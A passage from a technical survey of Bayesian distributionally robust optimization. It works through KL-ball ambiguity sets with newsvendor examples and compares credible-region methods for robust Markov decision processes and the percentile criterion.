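For the newsvendor with 14 busy days in 20, the posterior average profit from an order of 20 is 68.2, so she orders 20 if she uses the average. She also orders 20 if she uses the 5% quantile, as she did with the one-sided credible interval, and orders 10 if she uses the 2.5% quantile, as she did with the two-sided interval.

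All these figures assume that the model family contains the true distribution. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a single model, and every risk measure on the list approaches the expected cost under that model. If the model is wrong, the decision no longer has any safety margin.

### A ball around every model

Shapiro and colleagues replace the expected cost under each model with the worst expected cost over a KL ball around it:

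$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta|\text{data}}\Big[\sup_{Q:\,D_{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[G(x,\xi)]\Big].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the ball, whereas Gupta uses the same letter for the permitted risk. With a radius of zero, the problem is Bayesian risk optimization with the average as the risk measure.

Suppose the newsvendor sets $\varepsilon = 0.02$. The ball around $q = 0.7$ contains busy-day probabilities from 0.606 to 0.789, so the worst average profit from an order of 20 is 60.6 instead of 70. Averaged over the whole posterior, the worst-case profit is 58.9, compared with 68.2 without the balls. She still orders 20, and would switch to 10 only if the radius were above about 0.07.

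Her family of distributions already contains every distribution on two demand levels, so the balls add no new ones in this example. In a continuous model, a ball around an exponential distribution does add distributions of other shapes, though none that allow negative values.

### Finding the worst case with one extra variable

Searching a ball of distributions looks difficult, but it reduces to a search over one number. Take a model $P$, a cost $Z = G(x,\xi)$ and any $\lambda > 0$. Multiply the model's density by $e^{Z/\lambda}$ and rescale it, which shifts probability toward costly outcomes. If $P^\lambda$ is the result, then for any distribution $Q$

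$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P^\lambda) = D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]}{\lambda} + \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{Z/\lambda}\big].$$

The left-hand side is never negative, so every $Q$ in the ball satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Z] \;\le\; \lambda\varepsilon + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{Z/\lambda}\big].$$

Each $\lambda$ thus gives an upper bound on the worst case. The bound is exact when the divergence of $P^\lambda$ from $P$ is exactly $\varepsilon$, because $P^\lambda$ is then in the ball and reaches the bound. If the ball is too large for any $\lambda$ to do this, the bound approaches the highest possible cost as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. The Bayesian DRO problem therefore becomes

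$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta|\text{data}}\Big[\inf_{\lambda>0}\big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_\theta[e^{G(x,\xi)/\lambda}]\big\}\Big].$$

The formula requires only that the expectation inside the logarithm be finite for some $\lambda$. Shapiro and colleagues assume that it is finite for every $\lambda$, but their own tests with exponential demand meet only the weaker condition.

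Each $\theta$ has its own $\lambda$, which makes the problem a two-stage stochastic program. In their experiments, Shapiro and colleagues approximated it with 100 posterior draws of $\theta$ and 100 draws of demand for each. They also describe an easier version with one $\lambda$ for all parameters. Its value is at least as high because it limits only the average divergence over the posterior to $\varepsilon$, so the worst-case distributions can diverge more for the parameters where this raises the cost most.

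### What a small radius adds to the cost

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the best $\lambda$ is large, and the logarithm is close to its second-order expansion. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost under $P_\theta$, the bound is approximately

$$\lambda\varepsilon + \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The minimum is at $\lambda = \sigma/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, which gives $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Under $q = 0.7$, the daily profit from an order of 20 has a standard deviation of 45.8. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the approximate worst case is $70 - 0.2\times45.8 = 60.8$, close to the exact 60.6.

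Averaging over the posterior gives the Bayesian DRO objective for a small radius:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta|\text{data}}[\mu_\theta] + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta|\text{data}}[\sigma_\theta].$$

The margin depends on how much the cost varies from day to day, and does not increase with uncertainty about $\theta$. With a fixed radius, it also stays the same size as data accumulate, whereas the margin from Gupta's asymptotically optimal set is about $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt N$. To match that margin, the analyst would have to set the radius to about $1.35/N$, or 0.068 for 20 observations.

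A fixed radius makes sense for errors that come from choosing the wrong model family, because more data does not remove them. Shapiro and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the model in the family closest to the truth in KL divergence, if there is a single closest one. The decision then approaches the one with the best worst-case result over a ball around that model. The radius has to account for the gap between this model and the truth.

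### An average of worst cases compared with a single worst case

With a credible region, the worst parameter in the region determines the value of a decision, however unlikely that parameter is. Bayesian DRO weights each parameter by its posterior probability, so a bad but unlikely parameter has little effect.

The average is therefore not a bound that holds with a stated probability. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the newsvendor values an order of 20 at 58.9, but the posterior probability that the order's true average profit is below 58.9 is about 17%.

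The method can also ignore parameter uncertainty completely. Suppose she knew that either every day would be busy or every day would be quiet, and that the probability of busy was 15/22. Each model then gives one of the outcomes zero probability, so each ball contains only its centre. Bayesian DRO values an order of 20 at 68.2, whatever the radius, even though she has a 32% chance of earning nothing every day.

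Bayesian DRO is ordinary DRO over the set of all mixtures that take one distribution from each ball and weight them by the posterior. For a fixed decision, the mixture of the worst distributions in each ball has an expected cost exactly equal to the Bayesian DRO value. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, object that Bayesian DRO does not minimize a worst-case risk and has no single worst-case distribution. This objection is too strong, but it does apply to interpretation and computation, since the worst mixture has a separate $\lambda$ for every $\theta$ and usually no simple formula.

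### A ball around the posterior

Shapiro and colleagues also consider putting the ball around the posterior itself. The ambiguity set then contains probability distributions $\mathfrak p$ over the parameter whose KL divergence from the posterior is at most $\varepsilon$. The argument with $\lambda$ works as before, but with the expected cost under each model in place of the cost of each outcome:

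$$\min_{x,\;\lambda>0}\; \lambda\varepsilon + \lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{\theta|\text{data}}\Big[\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[G(x,\xi)]/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

For a small radius $\varepsilon$, this adds $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ posterior standard deviations of the expected cost. The newsvendor's posterior standard deviation for an order of 20 is 9.7, so at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ she values the order at 66.2 instead of 68.2.

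This variant is a form of Bayesian risk optimization with its own risk measure. If $\varepsilon = \ln(1/\alpha)$, the ball contains the posterior conditioned on any event of probability $\alpha$. The worst case over the ball is therefore at least as severe as the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the posterior. The variant protects against a misleading prior or sample, but every distribution in the ball is still a weighting of models from the original family.

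Liang, Liu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Optimization with Discrepancy-based Posterior Ambiguity*, develop a related idea for an investor who trades continuously and updates her estimate of her assets' unknown average growth rates as prices move. They put the ambiguity set around this estimate rather than around the whole posterior. They define the set using Wasserstein distance or the average size of the error, and let its radius shrink as she becomes more confident.

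When an investor trades repeatedly rather than once, the worst estimate may change over time, so a plan that is optimal today may not be optimal later. Liang and colleagues restore consistency by making the alternative estimates depend only on the time and the observed prices. They then derive a differential equation for the optimal strategy.

### Three ways to choose the radius

In Bayesian DRO the radius can vary with $\theta$. Shapiro and colleagues propose three rules.

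The radius for $\theta$ can be set to the full divergence $D_{KL}(Q_*\,\|\,P_\theta)$, where $Q_*$ is the true distribution. Every ball then contains $Q_*$, so the average of the worst cases is at least the true expected cost. Because $Q_*$ is unknown, the method estimates it by interpolating between observations, which requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

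**Half the divergence.** They argue that the full radius may be too cautious. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true expected cost is at most

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{Q_*}\!\left[\frac{q_*(\xi)}{f(\xi|\theta)}\right] - 1,$$

where $q_*$ is the true density and $f$ is the model's. Setting this equal to $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ gives $\varepsilon = \chi^2/2$. They then approximate the KL divergence by $\chi^2$ and conclude that half of the divergence is enough.

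That last step is wrong by a factor of two. For nearby distributions the KL divergence is about $\chi^2/2$, so the argument justifies the full radius. If the truth is $q = 0.6$ and the model has $q = 0.7$, the KL divergence is 0.0226 and $\chi^2$ is 0.0476. With half the KL divergence as the radius, the worst-case profit from an order of 20 is 63.0, higher than the true 60.

**The smallest ball that keeps the optimal decision.** This rule finds the smallest ball around $P_\theta$ that contains at least one distribution under which the truly optimal decision is optimal. That decision is unknown, so Shapiro and colleagues substitute the one that minimizes the sample average cost. In their tests, an unsold unit costs 3 and a unit of unmet demand costs 8, so the best order is the 8/11 quantile of demand. The ball only has to contain a distribution that puts probability 8/11 on demand up to that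 order. Matching this one probability usually takes a much smaller radius than matching the whole distribution, much as Lam's ball needs only one degree of freedom. The worst-case cost over the ball may therefore be lower than the true cost.

### Newsvendor tests with the right and wrong family

Shapiro and colleagues tested the rules with an exponential model for demand and a gamma prior on its rate. In one experiment, true demand followed a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, truncated at zero. In another, it was exponential with mean 20, so the model's family was correct. In each of 200 replications, they drew a sample, chose an order and computed the mean and variance of its cost under the true distribution. The table shows the results for samples of 20. The variance includes differences between replications.

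| Method | Order, wrong family | Mean cost | Variance | Mean cost, right family | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average (no ball) | 16.2 | 32.22 | 833 | 80.15 | 10,774 |
| Sample average | 17.0 | 32.20 | 754 | 80.70 | 10,570 |
| Smallest ball that keeps the decision | 18.3 | 33.22 | 601 | 80.18 | 8,969 |
| Half the divergence | 22.1 | 36.19 | 485 | 82.65 | 8,068 |
| Full divergence | 24.4 | 38.62 | 479 | 86.21 | 7,471 |
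| Best order if the truth were known | 17.4 | 30.96 | 641 | 77.66 | 9,761 |

With the wrong family, the smallest-ball rule raised the mean cost by 3% and cut the variance by 28% compared with the Bayesian average. With the right family, it cut the variance by 17% at almost the same mean cost. The variance falls because the rule places larger orders, which reduce the cost of the most expensive days, those with high unmet demand.

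The other rules led to orders far above the best order, partly because the estimated divergences were too large. With the right family and 20 observations, the divergence of the truth from a typical posterior draw is about $1/20 = 0.05$, but the estimate averaged 0.18. Halving the radius therefore improves the mean cost, even though the argument for halving it fails. The smallest-ball radius averaged 0.03 in both experiments.

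The wrong family did little harm in this test because an exponential distribution with the true mean demand of 12.9 leads to an order of 16.7, close to the best order of 17.4. The test therefore provides little evidence about cases in which the wrong family would lead to a very different decision.

Shapiro and colleagues also tried a range of fixed radii and compared the combinations of mean and variance that each method could reach. Bayesian DRO did better than Wasserstein DRO of order 2, which averages squared distances moved, when the assumed family of distributions was right, and worse when it was wrong. A Wasserstein ball of order 1 doesn't affect the decision in this problem, because it adds eight times its radius to the worst-case cost of every order quantity.

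In almost all experiments, Bayesian DRO did better than KL balls around the observed frequencies, which can only reweight demands that have already occurred. It still did better in a newsvendor problem with 15 demand levels in which a fifth of the data came from an unrelated distribution.

Protection worsened average performance more in other problems. With three products, the wrong model family and 10 observations, the smallest-ball rule raised the mean cost from 184 to 198 and cut the variance from 10,031 to 5,845. In a portfolio of five assets with 50 observations, it reduced the average return from 0.15 to 0.08, where the best possible was 0.17, and cut the variance from 0.62 to 0.27.

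In the portfolio test, the radius from this rule averaged 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the full divergence. The rule's radius could not exceed the full divergence if the analyst knew the truly optimal decision, because that decision is optimal under the true distribution. But the rule uses the best decision for the sample, which may be far from the truly optimal one. Shapiro and colleagues describe the choice between Bayesian DRO, KL balls and Wasserstein balls for general problems as an open question.

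### Bayesian ambiguity sets with one worst case

Dellaporta and colleagues want a single worst case and a cheaper computation. Their method, DRO-BAS (distributionally robust optimization with Bayesian ambiguity sets), comes in two versions. The posterior-predictive set is a KL ball around the posterior predictive distribution $P_n$, the average of the models over the posterior:

$$\{Q : D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_n)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

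The posterior-expectation set limits the average divergence from the models:

$$\{Q : \mathbb{E}_{\theta|\text{data}}[D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)]\le\varepsilon\}.$$

KL divergence is convex, so a distribution's divergence from the average model is at most its average divergence from the individual models. The posterior-expectation set therefore lies inside the posterior-predictive set of the same radius. Convexity also implies that the posterior-predictive set contains the mixtures behind Bayesian DRO.

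The worst case over the posterior-predictive set follows from the earlier argument with $P_n$ as the model:

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\;\lambda\varepsilon+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\big[e^{G(x,\xi)/\lambda}\big].$$

The dual problem has one multiplier $\lambda$ and one expectation. The worst-case distribution has a density proportional to $p_n(\xi)\,e^{G(x,\xi)/\lambda^*}$, where $p_n$ is the predictive density and $\lambda^*$ is the optimal $\lambda$.

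For the newsvendor, the predictive probability of a busy day is 0.682. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the worst-case profit over this set from an order of 20 is 58.7, almost the same as the Bayesian DRO value of 58.9. If she knew that either every day was busy, with probability 0.682, or every day was quiet, the set would still give 58.7, while Bayesian DRO would give 68.2. The values differ because the set does not distinguish uncertainty about the parameter from randomness in demand.

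### Why heavy tails break the predictive set

The posterior-predictive formula fails for a common model, normal demand with unknown mean and variance. Under the standard conjugate prior, the predictive distribution is a Student-t distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the moment-generating function $\mathbb{E}[e^{t\xi}]$ is infinite for every $t > 0$. The same happens with exponential demand and a gamma prior.

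The worst-case cost really is infinite for any positive radius, so the problem is not just with the formula. Suppose a distribution in the ball puts extra probability $\delta$ on demand near a huge value $K$. With Student-t tails, the divergence grows only like $\delta\ln K$, while the expected cost grows like $\delta K$. Increasing $K$ and shrinking $\delta$ can therefore raise the cost without limit while keeping the distribution in the ball. With normal tails, the divergence grows like $\delta K^2$, which rules this out.

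Dellaporta and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing $M$ samples from the predictive distribution and putting the ball around those. The worst case is then finite, but it grows without limit as $M$ increases, so the value the analyst computes depends on $M$.

### The posterior-expectation set for exponential families

The posterior-expectation set avoids this problem for exponential families, which include the normal, exponential, gamma and many other common distributions. Their densities have the form

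$$p(\xi|\eta) = h(\xi)\,e^{\eta^{\top}s(\xi) - A(\eta)},$$

where $\eta$ is the parameter, $s(\xi)$ holds summary statistics such as $\xi$ and $\xi^2$, and the convex function $A$ makes the density integrate to one. The log-density is linear in $\eta$ apart from the term $A(\eta)$. Averaging it over the posterior therefore replaces $\eta$ with its posterior mean $\hat\eta$ and $A(\eta)$ with its posterior average. This gives

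$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta|\text{data}}[D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\eta)] = D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\hat\eta}) + \mathcal{G}, \qquad \mathcal{G} = \mathbb{E}_{\eta|\text{data}}[A(\eta)] - A(\hat\eta) \ge 0.$$

The set is thus an ordinary KL ball around the single model $P_{\hat\eta}$, with radius $\varepsilon - \mathcal{G}$. Dellaporta and colleagues prove the result for conjugate priors, which give closed formulas for $\hat\eta$ and $\mathcal G$. The identity itself does not need conjugacy, so an analyst could estimate both quantities from posterior samples. The worst case is

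$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\;\lambda(\varepsilon-\mathcal{G})+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat\eta}\big[e^{G(x,\xi)/\lambda}\big],$$

and its distribution is $P_{\hat\eta}$ reweighted by $e^{G(x,\xi)/\lambda^*}$. Since $P_{\hat\eta}$ belongs to the family, a normal model keeps its light tails.

If $\varepsilon$ is below $\mathcal{G}$, the set is empty. For the newsvendor's posterior, $\mathcal{G}$ is about 0.023, so the set is empty at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. She needs $\varepsilon = 0.043$ to get a ball of radius 0.02. Its centre is $q = 0.690$, slightly above the posterior mean of 0.682, because the centre comes from averaging the log-odds $\eta = \log(q/(1-q))$ over the posterior rather than averaging $q$. The worst-case profit from an order of 20 is 59.6.

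With less data, the posterior is wider and $\mathcal{G}$ is larger, so subtracting it from a fixed $\varepsilon$ oddly gives a smaller ball. Dellaporta and colleagues say their method differs from KL balls around a point estimate because it carries posterior uncertainty into the set. For exponential families, however, the set is itself a ball around a point estimate, and the spread of the posterior only reduces its radius.

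### How large the tolerance has to be

For the posterior-expectation set to contain the true distribution $P^*$, the radius must be at least

$$\varepsilon^* = D_{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_{\hat\eta}) + \mathcal{G}.$$

The worst-case cost of every decision is then at least its true expected cost. At $\varepsilon^*$ the two $\mathcal{G}$ terms cancel, and the radius of the ball equals the divergence of the true distribution from $P_{\hat\eta}$.

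Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, an earlier and shorter version of the work, give a simple case. If demand is normal with known standard deviation $\sigma$, and the unknown mean has posterior mean $\mu_n$ and standard deviation $\sigma_n$, then

$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\sigma_n^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \varepsilon^* = \frac{(\mu^*-\mu_n)^2+\sigma_n^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

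where $\mu^*$ is the true mean. With $\sigma = 10$, 20 observations and a flat prior, $\sigma_n^2 = 5$ and $\mathcal{G} = 0.025$. If the posterior mean is off by 2 units, $\varepsilon^* = 0.045$.

The analyst does not know $\mu^*$, so she must estimate $\varepsilon^*$ from the data, and the estimate has no stated probability of being large enough. The radius needed for the posterior-predictive set is at most $\varepsilon^*$, so she can use the same estimate for both sets.

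### How DRO-BAS performed

Dellaporta and colleagues compared both versions with Bayesian DRO on the newsvendor problem, with the same costs of 3 and 8. They drew 500 data sets of 20 observations, tried 24 radii from 0.001 to 1, and recorded the mean and variance of the cost on new data. Each method used the same total number $M$ of simulated values. Bayesian DRO has to simulate demand separately for each parameter draw, so $M = 900$ allows about 30 parameter draws with about 30 demand values each.

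With five products and a correct normal model, both versions of DRO-BAS dominated Bayesian DRO, meaning that for every Bayesian DRO radius, some DRO-BAS radius gave both a lower mean and a lower variance. With one product and a correct exponential model, they dominated it only when $M$ was 25 or 100 and the Bayesian DRO radius was at least 0.5.

They also fitted a normal model to demand from a truncated normal distribution. The posterior-expectation version did better than both other methods at $M = 25$ and $100$, and all three performed similarly at $M = 900$. The earlier paper found the same pattern when the normal model was correct. So in the single-product tests, DRO-BAS had an advantage mainly because it needs fewer samples. Its objective did not lead to clearly better decisions once every method had enough samples.

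The saving in computing time was modest in these problems. For exponential demand and $M = 900$, each version of DRO-BAS took about 0.42 seconds and Bayesian DRO 0.72. It was much larger for portfolios, where the loss is linear in the returns. With a normal model, the worst-case expected loss of a portfolio $x$ over the posterior-expectation set is

$$\hat m^{\top}x+\sqrt{2(\varepsilon-\mathcal{G})}\,\sqrt{x^{\top}\hat\Sigma x},$$

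where $\hat m$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the losses under $P_{\hat\eta}$. The solver needs no samples at all. For Bayesian DRO the corresponding formula has $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ times the posterior average of $\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma x}$, which the analyst has to estimate from simulated covariance matrices.

Dellaporta and colleagues tested these methods on weekly returns of 28 Dow Jones stocks over 1,363 weeks. They fitted the model to 52 weeks, held the portfolio for the next 12 and repeated this over 109 windows. The posterior-expectation version and Bayesian DRO had similar combinations of mean and variance and similar cumulative returns. The posterior-predictive version did worse than both, even with 3,600 samples. Dellaporta and colleagues attribute this to sampling, since the other methods use exact formulas for the mean. The exact worst case over the posterior-predictive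 set is also infinite for every portfolio, because the predictive distribution is a Student-t.

The posterior-expectation version took about 0.01 seconds per problem. For Bayesian DRO, the paper's table lists 4.47 seconds and its text gives 3.38, so the posterior-expectation version was roughly 300 or more times faster. The figures for the posterior-predictive version also differ, at 1.34 and 0.21 seconds.

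## How are Bayesian sets used in Markov decision processes?

The methods so far apply to a single decision. A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions in which each choice affects the next situation. Suppose the newsvendor switches to goods that keep overnight. Each morning her stock is the state $s$, her order is the action $a$, and the day's profit is the reward $r_{s,a}$. Demand determines tomorrow's stock, which is $s'$ with probability $p_{s,a}(s')$. A policy $\pi$ gives an order for every stock level. Its return is the expected sum of all future rewards, where a reward $t$ days ahead has weight $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

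If she knew the transition probabilities, she could find the best policy from the Bellman equation. Let $v(s)$ be the value of state $s$, the highest return she can expect from there on. Then

$$v(s) = \max_a \big(r_{s,a} + \gamma\, p_{s,a}^{\top} v\big).$$

She can start from any guess for $v$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. She also has to estimate a separate distribution for every state and action. With 30 stock levels and 30 order sizes, that means 900 distributions, many with little data, and the estimation errors accumulate over time.

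### Robust plans and rectangular sets

A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ of transition models and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\rho(\pi,P),$$

where $\rho(\pi,P)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under model $P$. For general sets this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. It becomes easy if the set is rectangular, which means that each state and action has its own set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ and the worst case picks from each one separately. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also describes a broader class, s-rectangular sets, which can link the actions within a state but not different states. With rectangular sets, the robust Bellman update works like the ordinary one:

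$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}} \big(r_{s,a} + \gamma\, p^{\top} v\big).$$

### The percentile criterion

Robust MDPs are often a means to a different goal, the percentile criterion. The decision-maker wants the policy with the highest return $y$ that she can promise with posterior probability $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(\rho(\pi,P)\ge y \,\big|\, \text{data}\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

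Delage and Mannor (2010) showed that optimizing the percentile criterion is NP-hard. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) therefore approximates it with a robust MDP. If the ambiguity set contains $1-\delta$ of the posterior probability over transition models, the coverage argument for credible regions applies, and the robust return is a lower bound on the true return with probability at least $1-\delta$.

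Full coverage is more than the promise needs. Let $\hat v$ be the robust values of a policy, $v$ its true values and $p^*$ the true transition probabilities. Suppose that in every state the worst case for $\hat v$ is at least as bad as the truth:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}} p^{\top}\hat v \;\le\; p^{*\top}_{s,a}\hat v, \qquad a=\pi(s).$$

Then $\hat v(s)-v(s) \le \gamma\, p^{*\top}_{s,a}(\hat v - v)$ in every state. If $m$ is the largest value of $\hat v - v$, then $m\le\gamma m$, so $m$ cannot be positive and the robust values never exceed the true ones. This argument needs the sets' guarantee to hold only for the vector $\hat v$.

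### A credible region for every state and action

Russel and Petrik (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, first build the sets as credible regions. For each state and action, they draw transition distributions from the posterior and centre the set on their average, $\bar p_{s,a}$. They measure distance by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. They then choose the smallest radius for which the set contains a share $1-\delta/(SA)$ of the draws, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions.

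Dividing by $SA$ is again the Bonferroni correction, or union bound. Their safety theorem follows: with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust values are below the true values simultaneously for every state and policy.

The correction requires many posterior draws in large problems. With 50 states, 5 actions and $\delta = 5\%$, each region has to contain 99.98% of its posterior, so on average only one draw in 5,000 falls outside it.

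For comparison, Russel and Petrik use a frequentist set whose radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of observed transitions from that state and action. The term $2^S$ makes the radius grow roughly like $\sqrt S$. If the analyst knows how the values rank the states, $S$ can replace $2^S$, which gives a much smaller set.

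### A worked radius for three successor states

Russel and Petrik illustrate the sets with an example that has three possible successor states. Ten observed transitions led to them 3, 2 and 5 times. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Dirichlet with parameters 4, 3 and 6, and its mean is (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). If the first successor has value 1 and the others have value 0, the expected value is the probability of reaching the first. The table uses $\delta = 10\%$ for this one state and action, without the correction for other states and actions.

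| Method | L1 radius | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding set | 0.94 | 0 |
| Credible region | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10% quantile of the posterior | none | 0.15 |

A radius of 0.50 is just large enough to move a probability of 0.25 from one successor to another, since the move changes two entries by 0.25 each. This lowers the first probability from 0.31 to 0.06. The exact quantile is much higher because the credible region also has to cover errors in how the remaining probability is split between the other two successors, and that split does not affect the value.

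### Fitting the set to the value function

If the analyst knew $\hat v$, she could use the quantile directly. But $\hat v$ depends on the sets, and the sets depend on $\hat v$. Russel and Petrik's second method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), handles this circularity by trial:

1. Start with a guess for the value function and put it in a list.
2. For each state and action, find the smallest L1 ball that is safe for every value function $v$ on the list. A ball is safe for $v$ if it contains at least one distribution $p$ for which $p^{\top}v$ is no higher than the $\delta/(SA)$ quantile of the posterior.
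3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls.
4. If the balls are also safe for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and repeat.

If the list contains only one value function, the smallest ball is a single point. In the example above, the distribution (0.15, 0.35, 0.50) is enough, even though it has zero posterior probability. Every distribution with a lower first probability is also a safe ball of the smallest size, so an implementation has to choose one at the quantile to avoid a needlessly low guarantee.

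The loop may never end, so the implementation switches to credible regions after 100 rounds. Russel and Petrik prove that the resulting guarantee is safe, but not how close it is to the best possible one. The argument also works only in a Bayesian setting, because $\hat v$ is fixed given the data but varies with the estimation errors over repeated samples.

### Russel and Petrik's experiments

The experiments compared the methods by the average gap between the promised return and the true return of the best policy. The first test was a single update with five successor states worth 1 to 5, a uniform prior, 1,000 posterior draws and 200 simulated data sets. Credible regions gave a smaller gap than either Hoeffding set, and RSVF gave a smaller gap still. In a longer version of the paper, the promised return was allowed to exceed the true return 5% of the time. This never happened with the credible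 regions or the Hoeffding sets, and it happened about 5% of the time with RSVF.

The second test used an informative prior. The five states were stock levels, demand was normal with standard deviation 1, and the prior for its mean was centred on 3. The mean was now the only unknown in the transition probabilities, and credible regions did much better than Hoeffding sets. RSVF again did better than both. In both tests the true model was drawn from the same prior that the method used, which is the most favourable case for a Bayesian method.

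The same pattern appeared in full MDPs. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which a swimmer tries to reach the far end of a river, credible regions were only slightly better than Hoeffding sets, while RSVF was clearly better. This test used a uniform prior and 100 repetitions. In a model of pest control with 20 population levels and a prior from an exponential growth model, credible regions improved much more on Hoeffding sets. No robust method overestimated its policy's return in either problem, although the permitted rates of overestimation were 5% and 10%, so even RSVF was too cautious when there were many states.

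### Weighted norms

Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, keep the credible region but change its shape. Let $z$ hold the values of the successor states. For a ball of radius $\psi$ in a norm with weights $w$, they derive the bound

$$\min_p\, p^{\top}z \;\ge\; \bar p^{\top}z - \psi\,\|z-\lambda \mathbf 1\|_* \quad\text{for any number } \lambda,$$

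where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, which also depends on the weights. Subtracting $\lambda$ from every entry is harmless because probabilities sum to one. They then choose the weights that make the bound highest. For the L1 norm, the weight of successor $i$ is proportional to $|z_i-\lambda|$, with $\lambda$ halfway between the highest and lowest values. For the L∞ norm, which measures the largest single difference, it is proportional to $|z_i-\lambda|^{1/3}$, with $\lambda$ the median value. Behzadian and colleagues print the two formulas the other way round, but the derivation supports this order.

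An example used in two papers shows the effect the weights can have. Three successor states have rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior over their probabilities is Dirichlet with parameters 10, 10 and 1. With 100 posterior draws, *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) obtained an 80% credible region of L1 radius 0.277 and a guaranteed reward of 0.025. With many more draws, the radius is about 0.30 and the guarantee is about zero. The region is wide because the data leave it unclear how the probability splits between the first two successors, which have the same reward.

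The L∞ rule gives these two successors no weight. The region then limits only the third probability, keeping it within 0.045 of its mean of 0.048. This raises the guarantee to 0.135, compared with the exact 20% quantile of 0.153. The L1 rule doesn't help here because all three rewards are equally far from the midpoint, so the weights stay equal.

Russel and colleagues tested the weights on four problems, using 100 observations per state-action pair and 10,000 posterior draws. The table shows the guaranteed returns at 95% confidence.

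| Problem | Credible L1 region, equal weights | Weighted | Hoeffding L∞ set, equal weights | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 2,278 | 21,591 | 490 | 7,156 |
| Pest population | −107,348 | −7,552 | −133,427 | −42,236 |
| Inventory | 295 | 419 | 124 | 242 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole) | 23.9 | 26.4 | 22.9 | 26.0 |

The weights improved both kinds of set. Part of the Bayesian advantage comes from the prior, which was uniform over the successors observed in the data, so any transition missing from the data had probability zero in every model in the set.

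Behzadian and colleagues explain why shape matters more than volume. The promise falls short of the best percentile return by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\,\max_{p,q\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}(p-q)^{\top}\hat z_{s,a},$$

where $\hat z_{s,a}$ holds the reward plus discounted robust value of each successor. The inner maximum is the span of the set in the direction of the values. Their algorithm solves the MDP at the posterior mean, uses those values to set the weights, and then recomputes the radius so that the region still holds its required share.

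Across five problems, optimized L1 weights reduced the gap between the guaranteed return and the return at the posterior mean by an average factor of 2.8 for credible regions and 1.6 for frequentist sets. The gap fell from 77% to 12% of the return at the posterior mean in the cart-pole problem, but only from 97% to 90% in the inventory problem.

### A quantile at every state

Lobo and colleagues dispense with explicit sets. In each state they take the quantile of the posterior directly:

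$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_a \;\mathrm{quantile}_{\alpha}\big(p_{s,a}^{\top}(r_{s,a}+\gamma v)\big), \qquad \alpha = \delta/S,$$

where $r_{s,a}$ may now differ between successors. The update is still a contraction, so repeating it converges, and the result is a safe promise. It needs a correction only for the number of states, because a policy takes one action in each.

Gupta's large-sample result on the size of credible regions also applies to Markov decision processes, with $S-1$ free probabilities for each state and action. For 50 states and $\alpha = 5\%$, a credible region reaches at least 5.0 times as far as necessary in some direction. The union bound correction lowers $\alpha$ to $0.1\%$, which widens both the credible region and the smaller set that would suffice, and reduces the saving from using the smaller set by lowering the ratio to 3.0.

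Each policy was trained on posterior samples and evaluated by the 5% quantile of its return on other samples. The soft-robust method in the table uses a risk measure other than this quantile.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pests, small sample | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile update | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
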